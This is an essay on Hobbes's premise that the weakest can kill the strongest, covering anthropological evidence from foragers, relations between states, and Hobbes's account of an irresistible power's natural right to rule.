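# Hobbes's premise of natural equality, and what follows when one agent is invulnerable

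## What did Hobbes mean by natural equality, and how does it lead to a sovereign?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) used the premise of natural equality to argue that people need a government with absolute authority. He granted that people differ in strength and wit, but thought they differ too little for anyone to be safe from the rest. He concluded that everybody has reason to submit to a common power that can keep the peace. The argument is an early and elaborate case of social contract theory, which justifies political arrangements by the agreement that free and equal people would make. Because it assumes that anyone can be killed by others, it raises the question of whether someone with nothing to fear from the others, even all of them together, would have reason to submit.

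Hobbes lived through the political collapse that led to the English Civil War, and he came to think that virtually any government is better than a civil war (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*). He set out his theory in *The Elements of Law* (whose dedication is dated 9 May 1640 in *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*), *De Cive* ("On the Citizen", 1642) and *Leviathan* (1651). He includes the premise of natural equality in all three, but gives slightly different reasons for it in each.

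### What the premise claims

Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* concerns "the natural condition of mankind", which Hobbes elsewhere calls the state of nature: the condition of people with no common power over them. In this condition, Hobbes wrote, "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". A weak person can use "secret machination", which covers poison, ambush or a stabbing at night. Or he can join others who are in the same danger in a confederacy, Hobbes's word for a coalition formed for attack or defence. Secrecy can defeat someone who wins every open fight, because he still has to sleep, and a group attacking together may defeat someone too wary to be caught by a plot.

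Hobbes's earlier books explain why greater strength gives a person so little protection. In *The Elements of Law*, he observed that it takes little force to kill someone, so small differences in strength or knowledge between adults cannot protect anyone. In *De Cive*, he added that the human body is brittle and that a person's vigour and wisdom perish with it. He then wrote, in something close to a definition, that "they are equalls who can doe equall things one against the other". Since killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, he concluded that all who can kill are equals.

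This is an odd use of the word. By this definition a master swordsman and a baker are equals so long as the baker can manage the thing at all, although nobody would bet on the baker. A bare possibility of that kind would not trouble the swordsman much. What troubles him is Hobbes's further claim that killing the strongest is *easy*, and the rest of the argument needs that claim, because only a danger worth worrying about will change how a strong person behaves. (Whether it really is so easy is a separate question, and a partly empirical one.)

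Hobbes claimed that people are even more equal in mind than in body. Prudence, he said, is only experience, and equal time gives equal experience to people who apply themselves to the same things. He left out science because very few people have it, and in few matters. He also joked that nearly everyone believes himself wiser than nearly everyone else, and that there is no better sign of a fair distribution than that every man is content with his share. The joke is not evidence of equal intelligence, since people might be equally conceited and very unequally clever, but the conceit matters to what follows. Kinch Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, lists it among the reasons why natural differences never settle into a stable ranking: the stronger remain highly vulnerable to the weaker, people weak in one respect are strong in another, and few if any regard themselves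 as essentially inferior.

Hoekstra also points out that Hobbes reasons from premises that are generally but not universally true. Hobbes sets aside the rare man of science as an outlier, which is harmless. It is much less obvious that he could safely set aside someone whom nobody can hurt, because one such person changes everyone else's situation.

So Hobbes's premise is about vulnerability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, people are similar enough that no one is invulnerable or can expect to dominate the others. Hobbes is not claiming that people have equal talents or, at this point, equal moral worth.

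Hobbes also tells people to treat one another as equals, but that is a rule of conduct, which he defends separately. Aristotle had held that nature fits some people to command and others to serve. Hobbes replied that hardly anyone is foolish enough to prefer being governed to governing himself, and that people who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who distrust their own wisdom. He added that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so everyone must acknowledge everyone else as an equal.

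Scholars disagree about how far Hobbes believed in equality himself. Christopher Brooke, in *Non-Intrinsic Egalitarianism, from Hobbes to Rousseau*, treats the equality that Hobbes prescribes as strictly a means to civil peace. Eleanor Curran (2012), in *Hobbes on Equality*, agrees that Hobbes used equality as a means but argues that he also believed in it, and that his remarks look strikingly egalitarian beside those of the leading royalists of his day. Hobbes's hedge probably matters more here than his sincerity, because it makes the duty to acknowledge equality depend on what proud people will refuse to accept, and their refusal matters only if they can make trouble.

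### From equality to war

Hobbes argues that people who are equal in this sense will end up at war if they have no common power over them.

1. People are roughly equal in ability. Each can kill any other, so no one can claim for himself a benefit that others may not claim as well.

2. Equal ability produces equal hope. A person with no chance against a rival would leave the disputed field without a fight. Where the chances look comparable, both stay. How things look counts for a good deal, since in the state of nature people discover who is stronger only "by the event of battle".

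3. Hope turns shared desires into enmity. Two people who want the same thing, and cannot both have it, try to destroy or subdue each other. In *De Cive* this is the most frequent reason why people wish to hurt one another: they can neither share the thing nor divide it, so the strongest must have it, and only the sword shows who that is. Neither needs to be malicious. Usually each is only trying to stay alive.

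4. Competition breeds diffidence, Hobbes's word for distrust. Someone who plants, sows and builds on good land must expect others to come "with forces united" and take the crop, and perhaps his life or liberty as well. The invaders, once they have settled in, face the same danger from the next party. Confederacy protects the weak against the strong, but it also threatens anyone who has something worth taking.

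5. Diffidence makes it reasonable to strike first. Hobbes calls this anticipation: mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be dangerous. Some people make matters worse because they enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would happily live within modest bounds then cannot survive by defence alone, and they have to expand too.

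6. The result is war "of every man against every man". Hobbes counts three principal causes of quarrel in human nature. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". War in his sense does not require constant fighting. It is a stretch of time in which people know that others are willing to fight, much as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not one shower. While it lasts nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the product, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

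Hobbes does not blame the attackers, because he holds that everyone in the state of nature has the right of nature, the liberty to do whatever he judges necessary to preserve himself. In *De Cive*, he derives this right from the premise that everyone may reasonably protect his own life. A right to an end is useless without a right to the means. The person in danger must judge which means are necessary, because if another man may judge my peril, then I, being his equal by nature, may judge his judgement. Since a person might think almost anything useful to his survival, the right extends to everything, including other people's bodies. Hobbes saw that such a right is of little use, because a neighbour with an equal right and equal power will claim the same field. But it does mean that nobody in the state of nature acts unjustly, since Hobbes defines injustice as breaking a valid agreement and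 there are no valid agreements yet.

Equality also explains why the war does not end on its own. *De Cive* argues that it is perpetual because the fighters are equal, so no victory can end it. Even the strongest fighter cannot win and impose lasting order, because the people around him can still kill him in his sleep. *De Cive* says it would be a miracle if even he lived to old age.

Many modern readers treat steps 4 to 6 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. This reading invites the objection that people who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate by returning good for good and harm for harm, and would then need no sovereign. Hoekstra thinks the state of nature is poorly suited to such learning, which has to start with encounters where a mistake does little harm. In the state of nature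 a mistake may be fatal, killing or crippling the other party removes a future danger, and the same two people may never meet again. He cautions, though, that readers who use such models tend to leave out whatever in Hobbes does not fit. Hobbes offered three motives for conflict rather than one, which strengthens his conclusion. A population of the greedy, the timid and the proud will start fighting sooner than a population of any single type, because the timid then have more to fear.

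Hobbes thought this condition had never prevailed over the whole world, but he gave three examples of it: peoples in parts of America, countries in civil war, and kings, who face each other in "the posture of gladiators" with forts and spies on their frontiers. The American example is weak evidence, because his famous list of what life there lacked adapts a formula that, as Hoekstra shows, had become conventional in the century after Columbus. The example of kings is more instructive because it shows that the parties to a Hobbesian conflict can be whole states as well as single human beings. Hobbes concedes that hostility between kings does not bring the usual misery, because each king protects the industry of his own subjects. In what follows, an agent may be a person, a family, a state or any other body that acts as one.

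### From war to a sovereign

The remaining steps lead out of the war.

7. Reason proposes terms of peace. People fear death, want the things that make life comfortable, and hope to get them by working. These passions incline them to peace, and reason supplies the rules, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. A law of nature forbids a person to do what would destroy his own life. The fundamental one is to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. From it Hobbes derives another: each should lay down his right to all things, when others are willing to do the same, and be content with as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. The proviso is essential. Someone who disarms alone makes himself prey.

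8. People make a covenant, an agreement in which at least one side trusts the other to perform later. In the state of nature ordinary covenants are nearly useless. Any reasonable suspicion makes them void, and whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Words are too weak to hold people without the fear of some power that can punish them, and among equals nobody has that power. So people have to create it, and they do so by a covenant of a special form. Each says to each of the others, in effect: I give up my right of governing myself to this man, or this assembly, on condition that you do so too.

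9. The man or assembly they name becomes the sovereign, whose commands the subjects have agreed to treat as their own acts. The sovereign now has the use of everyone's strength, and can frighten each person into keeping his word to the rest. Other covenants become safe to make.

An obvious worry about step 8 is that if covenants without a sword are "but words", nothing seems to hold people to the covenant that creates the sovereign. Part of the answer is that this covenant, unlike a promise to deliver grain next autumn, produces its own enforcer at once, provided that enough people act on it together. It is harder to see how they manage this when each has reason to let the others go first, and Hobbes's argument is less persuasive here than elsewhere.

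Hobbes is more careful in arguing that nothing less than a sovereign would do. A small band gives no security, because a few extra men on the other side would be enough to tip the balance and encourage an attack. A large crowd gives none either if each member follows his own judgement, because the members get in one another's way and a few people who agree among themselves can subdue them all. A common commander for one battle or war is not enough, because the alliance dissolves when the enemy is gone. Bees and ants live together without a government, but their private good coincides with the common good, and they do not compete for honour or think they could govern better. Human agreement is artificial and needs a common power to make it last.

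In *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the subjects covenant with one another and that the sovereign, who is not a party to the covenant, promises them nothing. He gives two arguments for this. First, the sovereign could not have made a promise to the people as a single body, because before there is a sovereign they are only a multitude and not one person. He could have made a separate promise to each man, but those promises lapse once he holds power, because any act a subject complains of is then that subject's own act, done in his name and with his authority. Second, if some subjects say the sovereign has broken a promise and others say he has not, no judge stands above both sides to settle the dispute. It would have to be settled by force, which is the condition they set up the sovereign to escape.

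Hobbes therefore accepts that a sovereign can behave badly, but holds that he cannot do his subjects an injustice. William Edmundson (2025), in *Hobbes, Toleration, Stability, Government*, describes Hobbes as deriving distressing conclusions from good ideas, including natural equality and government by consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, however, subjects keep the right to defend their own lives, even against the sovereign, and their duty to obey ends when he can no longer protect them.

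A sovereign can also arise more directly, through conquest. A conqueror may spare the defeated on condition that they obey, and Hobbes regards sovereignty won this way as no less legitimate than the kind people set up by agreement. People submit out of fear in both cases, but those who agree on a sovereign fear each other, while the defeated fear the conqueror.

### The strongest agent and the invulnerable agent

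Hobbes's argument does not require people to be equally strong. Somebody is the strongest in any group, but [The Elements of Law] argues that nobody has enough might to be sure of preserving himself for long.

 Being the strongest is a matter of rank, and rank is compatible with great danger.

A person can be much stronger than anyone else and still be vulnerable. Suppose ten people's strengths add up when they fight together, and nine of them have strength 1 while the tenth has strength 3. The tenth can beat any one or two of the others but loses to four. With strength 8, he still loses to all nine together. Above 9, he can defeat any confederacy, but someone could still poison him. He is safe only if he is protected against both confederacy and secret killing, the two routes Hobbes named.

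From here on, an invulnerable agent is one that no other agent, nor all the others together, can seriously harm or credibly threaten. Hobbes remarked in *Leviathan* that the number of allies a person needs for security is not fixed, but depends on the enemy he fears. Enough allies can provide security against the strongest man in the valley, but no number can provide it against an invulnerable agent.

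Two kinds of agent can look invulnerable when they are not. A tyrant may live to old age because his enemies never unite to kill him, but he is safe only while they stay divided. A sovereign can also look invulnerable. Hobbes calls the commonwealth a "mortal god", and the terror it inspires is real, but its strength comes from its subjects' obedience. If they all stopped obeying, the sovereign could be killed like anyone else.

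Invulnerability is also different from self-sufficiency. A self-sufficient agent needs nothing from the others. An invulnerable agent may still want their labour, knowledge or company, so they can withhold these even though they cannot harm it. Hobbes's human beings are neither invulnerable nor self-sufficient, so he seldom had to distinguish the two. He did consider what he called irresistible power, which he thought carried a right to rule.

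If one invulnerable agent lives among people who are as equal to one another as Hobbes believed, those people still have every reason to fear each other, and perhaps to set up a sovereign among themselves. Which of the nine steps still apply between them and the invulnerable agent?

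## Is it true that the weakest can kill the strongest?

All nine steps depend on the first, and Hobbes gave little evidence for it beyond what his readers already knew: human bodies are fragile, and anyone can be stabbed or killed in their sleep. Anthropologists have since gathered more evidence, mostly from hunter-gatherers who have no police, no prisons and no chief whom anyone has to obey. These groups are about the closest recorded examples of people living without a common power over them.

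### Hunters and their weapons

The premise is false of chimpanzees, because the weakest cannot kill the strongest on his own and no chimpanzee can poison him. In *Zoon politikon* (2019), Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Christopher Boehm point out that a male chimpanzee attacked in his sleep wakes up and fights, and the surprise does him little harm. They cite cases from the primatologist Richard Wrangham in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes and still failed to kill him. Larger coalitions do sometimes kill a high-ranking male, so he is not invulnerable.

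Humans differ because they have weapons that kill quickly and from a distance. The anthropologist James Woodburn, who did fieldwork among the Hadza of Tanzania, thought weapons were a large part of why some foragers are so equal. In a 1982 paper he divided hunter-gatherers into two kinds. "Immediate-return" peoples eat what they get within a few days and own little more than they can carry. "Delayed-return" peoples own things worth controlling, such as boats, nets, beehives and stored food, and they have lineages and ranks. He found that immediate-return peoples systematically remove distinctions of wealth, power and status, and he attributed this partly to their hunting weapons, which kill people as well as game. In a passage that Gintis and colleagues quote, he wrote that every man, "however physically weak, cowardly, unskilled or socially inept", has the means to kill in secret anyone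 he sees as a threat, and that there is no effective protection against ambush.

This nearly repeats Hobbes's own sentence, but Woodburn had lived with the people he was writing about. He examined three African societies, though, and did not count killings. He reasoned from the weapons men carried to the caution they showed. He was also writing about men, whereas Hobbes meant the premise to cover women too. Hobbes denied in *Leviathan* that the difference in strength or prudence between a man and a woman is always great enough to settle who rules without a fight. Most of the evidence from foragers has no bearing on whether the premise holds between men and women.

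In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed 48 small societies, not all of them foragers. He concluded that their members keep one another level on purpose, and that what looks like an absence of hierarchy is really followers dominating their leaders. They kill only as a last resort. Aboriginal groups in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, got rid of aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed over a quarrelsome man who was "strong in magic" to a vengeance party from another people. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm left out the Gebusi of New Guinea, who kill people they take for sorcerers, because their ethnographer doubted that they were consciously picking out the aggressive.

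According to Gintis and colleagues, the group typically first warns a man who threatens or kills others, then shuns him, and if that does not work, appoints somebody to kill him, usually a close relative. Choosing a relative makes sense given Boehm's observation that in feuding societies, a clan will retaliate if outsiders kill one of its aggressive men, but can put him to death itself without provoking retaliation. In a later and larger project, published in 2012, Boehm located 339 detailed studies of hunter-gatherers, picked out 150 societies whose way of life resembles that of people in the late Ice Age, and coded first fifty and then sixty-five of them. He found that these societies also controlled people who tried to dominate others.

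There are real cases of both of Hobbes's routes, stealth and confederacy. But his argument needs the killing to be easy, and that is much harder to judge from this evidence. A sample of egalitarian societies will include the bullies who failed, but it may miss some who succeeded, because they became chiefs and their societies stopped being egalitarian. Nobody has a figure for how often that happened.

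Boehm himself qualified this, writing that a community can readily kill its leader where the leader has no bodyguards and no loyal police. Gintis and colleagues build a theory of political history on much the same point. In their account, lethal weapons and people's dependence on one another for food ended the older order in which the strongest male ruled, and leaders afterwards had to persuade. From about 10,000 years ago, people began to accumulate wealth, which a leader can use to buy allies and pay guards to stop his subordinates from killing him. Dominance returns wherever the gains from holding the top position exceed the cost of the guards. It returned slowly, since farming at first produced great political inequality in only a few societies.

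If this is right, weapons created natural equality and guards weaken it, so it is not a fixed fact about human bodies. Even a guarded ruler has to trust the guards, and protection sometimes fails. In 1610, when Hobbes was twenty-two, a man with a knife killed Henry IV of France in his coach. But the claim that a determined assassin sometimes succeeds is much weaker than the claim that the weakest can easily kill the strongest.

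The forager evidence also counts against steps 2 to 6, because equal vulnerability does not lead to war as reliably as they imply. People in these bands can all kill one another, yet they mostly live at peace within the band, settle their quarrels by talking, and have no sovereign. Gintis and colleagues also cite extensive trade between hunter-gatherer groups as evidence against a war of all against all. Hobbes could reply that a band which agrees to execute a bully is acting as a common power. That seems fair, but this common power has no ruler, and it is apparently enough to keep the peace in a group of a few dozen.

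### Weapons, talk and the option of leaving

Wrangham has argued that Gintis and his co-authors overstate the role of weapons. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), he compares nine explanations of why our species became less prone to hot-tempered violence, a change he dates to roughly the last 300,000 years. He considers weapons a poor explanation because they are older than that and other human species had them too. He prefers an explanation he calls language-based conspiracy. To kill a better fighter without much risk, the weaker men have to tell each other that they want him dead, find out who agrees, and settle on a time and place. Chimpanzees can do none of this, so they cannot plan an attack on an alpha male.

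This makes Hobbes's case depend more on the confederacy than on the lone poisoner. A weak man with a spear is still at a disadvantage against a strong man with a spear, though Woodburn answered that he can ambush the strong man instead of facing him. Woodburn and Wrangham may be describing different killings, a private ambush and a collective execution, and Hobbes allowed for both. Wrangham admits that the record of executions is thin, because the practice tends to disappear very quickly, and that nobody has tested how many executions it would have taken to change the species. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021) also discusses rival theories that don't require killing, including one in which people used language to exclude aggressive men. Hobbes's premise requires only that people who can talk and carry weapons can kill a bully,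 which both sides accept even though they disagree about what shaped human nature.

Other critics doubt that foragers were so equal. The review *Whither dominance?* (2024) notes that behaviour does not fossilise, and cites Singh and Glowacki, who argue that recent prehistory held many kinds of society rather than a single egalitarian kind. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes and Chris von Rueden (2025) attribute the equality that does exist to several processes at once. People demand a share of one another's food, pool risks, cut down those who seek status, build reputations for generosity, decide by consensus, and move camp. Moving camp matters most here, because a man who can walk away from a bully does not need to shoot him. The fact that nobody rules a camp is therefore weaker evidence of mutual deadliness than Woodburn's argument suggests.

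Conspiring is also harder in large groups, because confederates have to know and trust each other, and that takes time which people also need for hunting, gathering and sleep. In the computer model of *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017), where gossip holds coalitions together, control from below becomes impractical in groups of more than about 150. The population then splits into rival coalitions, which may fight or end up under chiefs. The modellers took the figure from earlier work as an assumption, and they mention larger peoples who kept an egalitarian outlook, among them the Iroquois Confederation. Still, it is a reason to doubt that what holds in a small band holds in a kingdom of millions, where the people who would have to conspire have never met. Hobbes used the same difficulty when he argued that a few people who agree can subdue a large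 crowd.

Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest is roughly true of armed adults in small groups without guards. In a large society such a killing is still possible, but the possibility would much less often worry a powerful man.

### Does Hobbes need it to be a fact?

Many readers have found the premise so unconvincing that they look for another way to interpret it. In *Democratic Tendencies in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Sarah Meier (2018) sorts the critics into those who call it plainly false, those who think Hobbes was being ironic or rhetorical, and those who think it irrelevant because an absolute sovereign leaves little or no equality.

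The best evidence for a different reading is the ninth law of nature in *Leviathan*, which requires people to acknowledge one another as equals. Hobbes calls the breach of this law pride. He argues that if nature has made people equal, they should admit it, and if it has not, they should still admit equality for the sake of peace. His argument therefore doesn't depend on whether people are naturally equal. The tenth law defines equal terms by forbidding anyone who enters the peace to keep a right that he would not be content for everyone else to keep.

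Kinch Hoekstra's later essay "Hobbesian Equality" (2012) treats the second branch as the heart of the doctrine. In the essay, Hobbes's equality is a requirement of peace. People must treat one another as equals if they want to stop fighting, whether or not anyone could show by measurement that they are equal. This reading is attractive because it explains why Hobbes was so casual about the evidence and why he joked in the middle of what looks like a proof. It also fits his purpose, since a proud nobleman may deny that his tenants are his equals but cannot so easily deny that they will fight him over it.

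Chapter 13 counts against reading equality as a rule that people ought to follow, because it makes equality the source of the hope that sets them against each other. A rule could not produce that hope in a condition where, as Hobbes insists, hardly anyone can safely follow it. Hobbes also gives physical reasons for equality, such as the frailty of the body, which a requirement of peace would not need. In his earlier chapter on the natural condition, Hoekstra himself treats the premises there as general truths about people, with exceptions. Hobbes's examples of civil war and kings also make sense only if he was describing something real.

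Hobbes may need only a belief in equality to explain why war breaks out, but he needs actual equality to explain why it doesn't end in one man's victory. People who wrongly think themselves a match for their neighbours will contest a field just as stubbornly as people who really are. But suppose that everyone in a valley believes himself the equal of everyone else, when one man is in fact far stronger than all the others together and safe from poison and ambush. War breaks out, and he wins it. The case for setting up a sovereign by agreement depends on the war having no natural end, so that step, at least, requires people to be equal in fact.

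The second branch of Hobbes's ninth law, which forbids pride, does not require people to be equal in power. It assumes instead that they will refuse peace on unequal terms. This gives a reason to treat them as equals only to someone who wants peace and cannot have it without them. Hobbes thinks pride is forbidden because proud people get themselves and others killed.

The law gives an invulnerable agent no Hobbesian reason to admit an equality that does not exist. Suppose the others tell it that they consider themselves its equals and will make no peace until it agrees. This would alarm a human being, because people who have not made peace may attack in the night, but the invulnerable agent already has all the safety that peace could give. The others' belief will not last long either, if Hobbes is right that people in the state of nature learn who is stronger by fighting. After a few failed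 attacks they will stop thinking of themselves as its equals, and then even the premise about their temper will be false.

The law still applies among the others, though, who can hurt each other as much as ever. The agent may also have a reason to bargain with them if it is not self-sufficient. Suppose it wants grain and they will not plant until it accepts equal terms. It may then even have to concede what they ask. But its reason to bargain comes from wanting grain, not from the fear in Hobbes's argument, and would vanish as soon as it learned to grow its own.

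Meier offers another way to save natural equality, arguing that Hobbes grounds it in right and not in rough equality of strength. Everyone has the same right of nature, and with no agreed standard of human excellence and no recognised authority, nobody can claim to judge better on another's behalf. On this view, the ninth law is a serious condition on how any commonwealth must treat its subjects. The Earl of Clarendon, a royalist contemporary, took Hobbes's egalitarian side seriously enough to call him a "faithful Leveller", which he meant as an insult. Meier's reading is an improvement in that equality of right survives a great difference in strength. But it does not protect the weak, because Hobbes's right of nature is a liberty and puts nobody else under a duty. An invulnerable agent may have exactly the same right to a farmer's field as the farmer does, and the farmer could not stop the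 agent from taking it.

### Are states equal?

Hobbes's example of kings implies, as Hoekstra notes, that all commonwealths are always in the state of nature towards one another. But Hobbes did not say that kingdoms are equal, and states differed greatly in size. France had some twenty million people, and the republic of Geneva had fewer than twenty thousand. No Genevan could have killed France by stealth. When an assassin killed the French king in 1610, France had a new king the same day. Hobbes held that a commonwealth needs a settled rule of succession to give it an "artificial eternity of life", which the human body lacks.

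In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations theorist Hedley Bull argued that states are less vulnerable than persons, so an argument about persons in the state of nature does not carry over to them. He cited Spinoza's remark that a man has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can guard itself against such troubles. He also cited the military theorist Clausewitz's point that war does not consist of a single instantaneous blow, so a state under attack generally has time to respond. States are unequally vulnerable, and a great power has had little to fear from a small one acting alone. States can still defeat a great power by confederacy, as they did Napoleon's France, but secret killing has almost no equivalent among them. These differences may partly explain why states have lived for centuries without a sovereign over them. Hobbes's own remark about kings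 protecting their subjects' industry is consistent with this explanation.

David Gauthier suggested in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons make states as vulnerable to one another as persons are. A country with a few dozen warheads can destroy a far larger one. By the definition in *De Cive*, two countries that can destroy each other are equals, however much they differ in population or wealth. As more countries acquire nuclear weapons, relations among states come closer to the condition that Hobbes described for persons.

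There is much to this, but the equality is uneven. Most states have no nuclear weapons and remain as unequal as before. Among those that have them, equality depends on whether each state's weapons would survive an attack and reach their target. A government that keeps its few missiles in places the enemy knows is like a weak man whose knife the strong man can take away before he uses it. Two states in that position have an even more urgent form of Hobbes's reason to strike early.

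Where the weapons would survive an attack, on submarines for instance, mutual vulnerability encourages both sides to wait, which is nearly the reverse of what Hobbes expected. A person who kills his rival in the night has nothing more to fear from him, but a state that attacks a rival with such weapons must expect to be destroyed in return. Anticipation, the fifth step towards war, is then no longer prudent. This depends entirely on the state of the technology. If one state could destroy every other arsenal before launch, or stop the missiles in flight, the others would be no more its equals than Geneva was the equal of France.

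## What did Hobbes say about a person whom nobody could resist?

In *De Cive* and again in *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagined a man so powerful that all the others together could not resist him. He concluded that this man would have had a right to rule them without anybody's agreement. He gave the case only a few lines each time, because both chapters are about God and he used the example to explain God's right to rule.

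Hobbes had political reasons for wanting to explain God's right to rule. During the Civil War, clergymen claimed to represent the kingdom of God, which implied that people should obey them before the king. According to Jones's *The Natural Kingdom of God in Hobbes's Political Thought*, Hobbes told Charles II in 1662 that he had written *Leviathan* out of indignation at such claims. Hobbes argued instead that, for the present, God rules only through natural reason, whose laws anyone can work out. He then needed a source for God's right other than a covenant, because on his reading of scripture God had made a covenant with only one people, and the right was supposed to extend over everybody.

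The argument does not depend on theology, though. Hobbes stated it about a man, and wrote elsewhere that irresistible power has the same effect "in whomsoever it be found".

### A right he would never have given up

In chapter 15 of *De Cive*, Hobbes begins by claiming that any right over other people comes either from nature or from contract. By nature everyone had a right to all things, and he took this to include a right to rule everyone else, so the duke and the tailor each had a right to rule the other. People gave up this right because they feared each other, since keeping it among equals meant war.

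Hobbes then supposes a man so much more powerful than the rest that "all of them with joyned forces could not have resisted him". This man would have had nothing to fear from keeping his right and no reason to give it up, so he would have kept it, and with it dominion over all the others, although none of them had promised him anything. Hobbes concludes that anyone whose power others cannot resist, and therefore God, derives the right of sovereignty "from the Power it selfe".

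That phrase is a little misleading, since power does not create the right in this argument. Even the weakest man had it, and power only explains why one man never loses it. Hobbes is clearer about this in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Kingdome of God by Nature", where he says that to show how a right to rule can come from nature, he only has to find a case in which it is never taken away.

*De Cive* and *Leviathan* give slightly different reasons why ordinary people gave up the right to rule others. In *De Cive* they did so because keeping it was dangerous. In *Leviathan* Hobbes adds that they could not have enforced the right, whereas a man with irresistible power could have. The addition matters because someone can be safe without being able to rule. A hermit in a fortress that nobody can enter is invulnerable, but he may be unable to make anyone outside do anything. By the reasoning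 of *De Cive*, he has no cause to give up his right to rule the people outside. By the reasoning of *Leviathan*, he is in the same position as they are, because he cannot enforce the right either. Hobbes's own example is a man who is safe from the others and can also compel them, so he has no cause to give up the right by either reasoning.

Hobbes also holds that someone who can beat any few of his neighbours, but not all of them together, has the same reason as they do to give up his right. He loses that reason only if he can beat them all together and is also safe from poison and ambush. Hobbes mentions only the need to beat their joined forces here, which is enough for God, whom nobody can poison or ambush, but not for a human being.

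Hobbes adds in passing in *De Cive* that the irresistible man could have "preserved both himselfe and them", and in *Leviathan* that the man would have ruled and defended them all at his own discretion. This describes what the man could do, but nothing in the argument gives him a reason to defend anybody else. Hobbes states the consequence openly in the same passage of *Leviathan*, where he says that the right of "afflicting men at his pleasure" belongs to God because he is omnipotent, not because he is their creator or is gracious.

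### Obedience from weakness

In *De Cive* Hobbes argues that if God's right to rule comes from his power, then people's obligation to obey him comes from their weakness. It cannot come from a contract, since there was none. Hobbes calls this a natural obligation and distinguishes two kinds. In the first, physical obstacles take away a thing's liberty, and in this sense heaven, earth and all creatures obey the laws of their creation. In the second, hope or fear takes liberty away, so that the weaker party, despairing of his power to resist, "cannot but yeeld to the stronger". People owe God obedience in this second way.

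Hobbes knew that readers would find this hard to accept, so he added a note asking them to imagine two omnipotent beings and consider which would have to obey the other. He expected them to agree that neither would. If so, he says, people are subject to God because they are not omnipotent. He found the same idea in Christ's warning to Paul not to kick against the pricks, since Paul lacked the power to resist.

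The note proves less than Hobbes wanted. If neither omnipotent being has to obey, then perhaps nobody has to obey unless he is the weaker, but that does not show that the weaker must obey *because* he is weaker. Someone who thinks that we owe obedience to a creator out of gratitude can accept Hobbes's case, because neither of his two beings made the other. If one had made the other and given it equal power, a believer in gratitude would say that the second owes the first something, and the note gives him no reason to change his mind.

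Hobbes's main argument requires people to be equally able to hurt one another, because that is why they make peace. The two omnipotents are equals by the definition in *De Cive*, since each can do to the other what the other can do to it. But neither can do anything to the other, so they have no fear of each other and no reason to set up a sovereign. Equality without the ability to hurt one another would leave everyone's rights unchanged.

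Later in the same chapter Hobbes considers whether subjects would need to swear oaths to a ruler nobody could resist. An oath calls down God's anger on the swearer if he breaks his word. Hobbes argues that it makes sense to swear by God because God knows whether the swearer is deceiving and can punish anyone, however powerful. If there were a man from whom his subjects could not hide their malice, and whom no human power could resist, their promises would be enough without oaths, because he could punish any breach himself.

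Hobbes requires this ruler to have both knowledge and power. If people could deceive him, he could punish only the cheats he found out, even if nobody could resist him. With both knowledge and power, he could make it safe for his subjects to trust one another's word, as the covenant of each with each was meant to do. But that would depend on whether he cared to punish one subject for cheating another, and Hobbes says nothing to show that he would.

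### Conquerors, infants and beasts

Hobbes treats an ordinary conqueror differently. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, he says the conqueror's right to rule comes from the covenant in which the defeated promise to obey, not from the victory. A captive who has promised nothing and is kept in prison or chains owes the victor no obedience, and may escape or even kill his master without injustice.

The difference arises because a master's advantage is local and temporary, even though a man in chains is about as helpless before his master as people are before God. Chains break, guards fall asleep, and the captive may have friends. A conqueror who wants his captives to work in the fields has to unchain them, and because he is still vulnerable, he needs some assurance that they will not kill him. He gets it by accepting their promise in exchange for their lives and some bodily liberty.

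Hobbes spells out this reasoning in the first chapter of *De Cive*. The stronger, he says, may rightfully compel the weaker to give security for his future obedience, as a healthy man may compel a sick one, or an adult a child. He thought it would be absurd to release someone weak who is in your power, since this would make him both strong and an enemy. He concludes more generally that sure and irresistible power gives a right to rule those who cannot resist. In *The Elements of Law* he had put it more bluntly: "irresistible might in the state of nature is right". So he did not always reserve the doctrine for God, but also applied it to people who temporarily have someone entirely in their power.

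Infants are the clearest such case. In the state of nature, Hobbes says, a newborn is first in the power of its mother, who may raise it or abandon it. If she raises it, she has dominion over it. In *Leviathan*, he derives a parent's dominion from the child's consent, either express or shown by other sufficient signs, and not simply from the parent's power. His reason is that everyone is supposed to promise obedience to whoever has the power to save or destroy him. It is hard to believe that a newborn promises anything, and Hobbes says elsewhere in the book that children without reason cannot make covenants. The supposed promise makes more sense as a statement about the future. According to *De Cive*, the mother is understood to raise the child on condition that it will not become her enemy when it grows up. She wants something like a covenant because her enormous advantage will last only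 about fifteen years.

In the preface to *De Cive*, Hobbes also says that children who cry and strike their parents when they do not get what they want are free from guilt, because they cannot hurt anyone and because, lacking reason, they have no duties. If they still behave this way when they have grown up and acquired the power to do harm, they become wicked. A wicked man, he says, is almost the same as "a child grown strong and sturdy". So gaining power is part of what makes a person guilty. Yet Hobbes holds that a being with unlimited power can do nothing unjust. His view therefore has the odd result that only people who can hurt others but cannot overpower them all can do wrong by hurting them.

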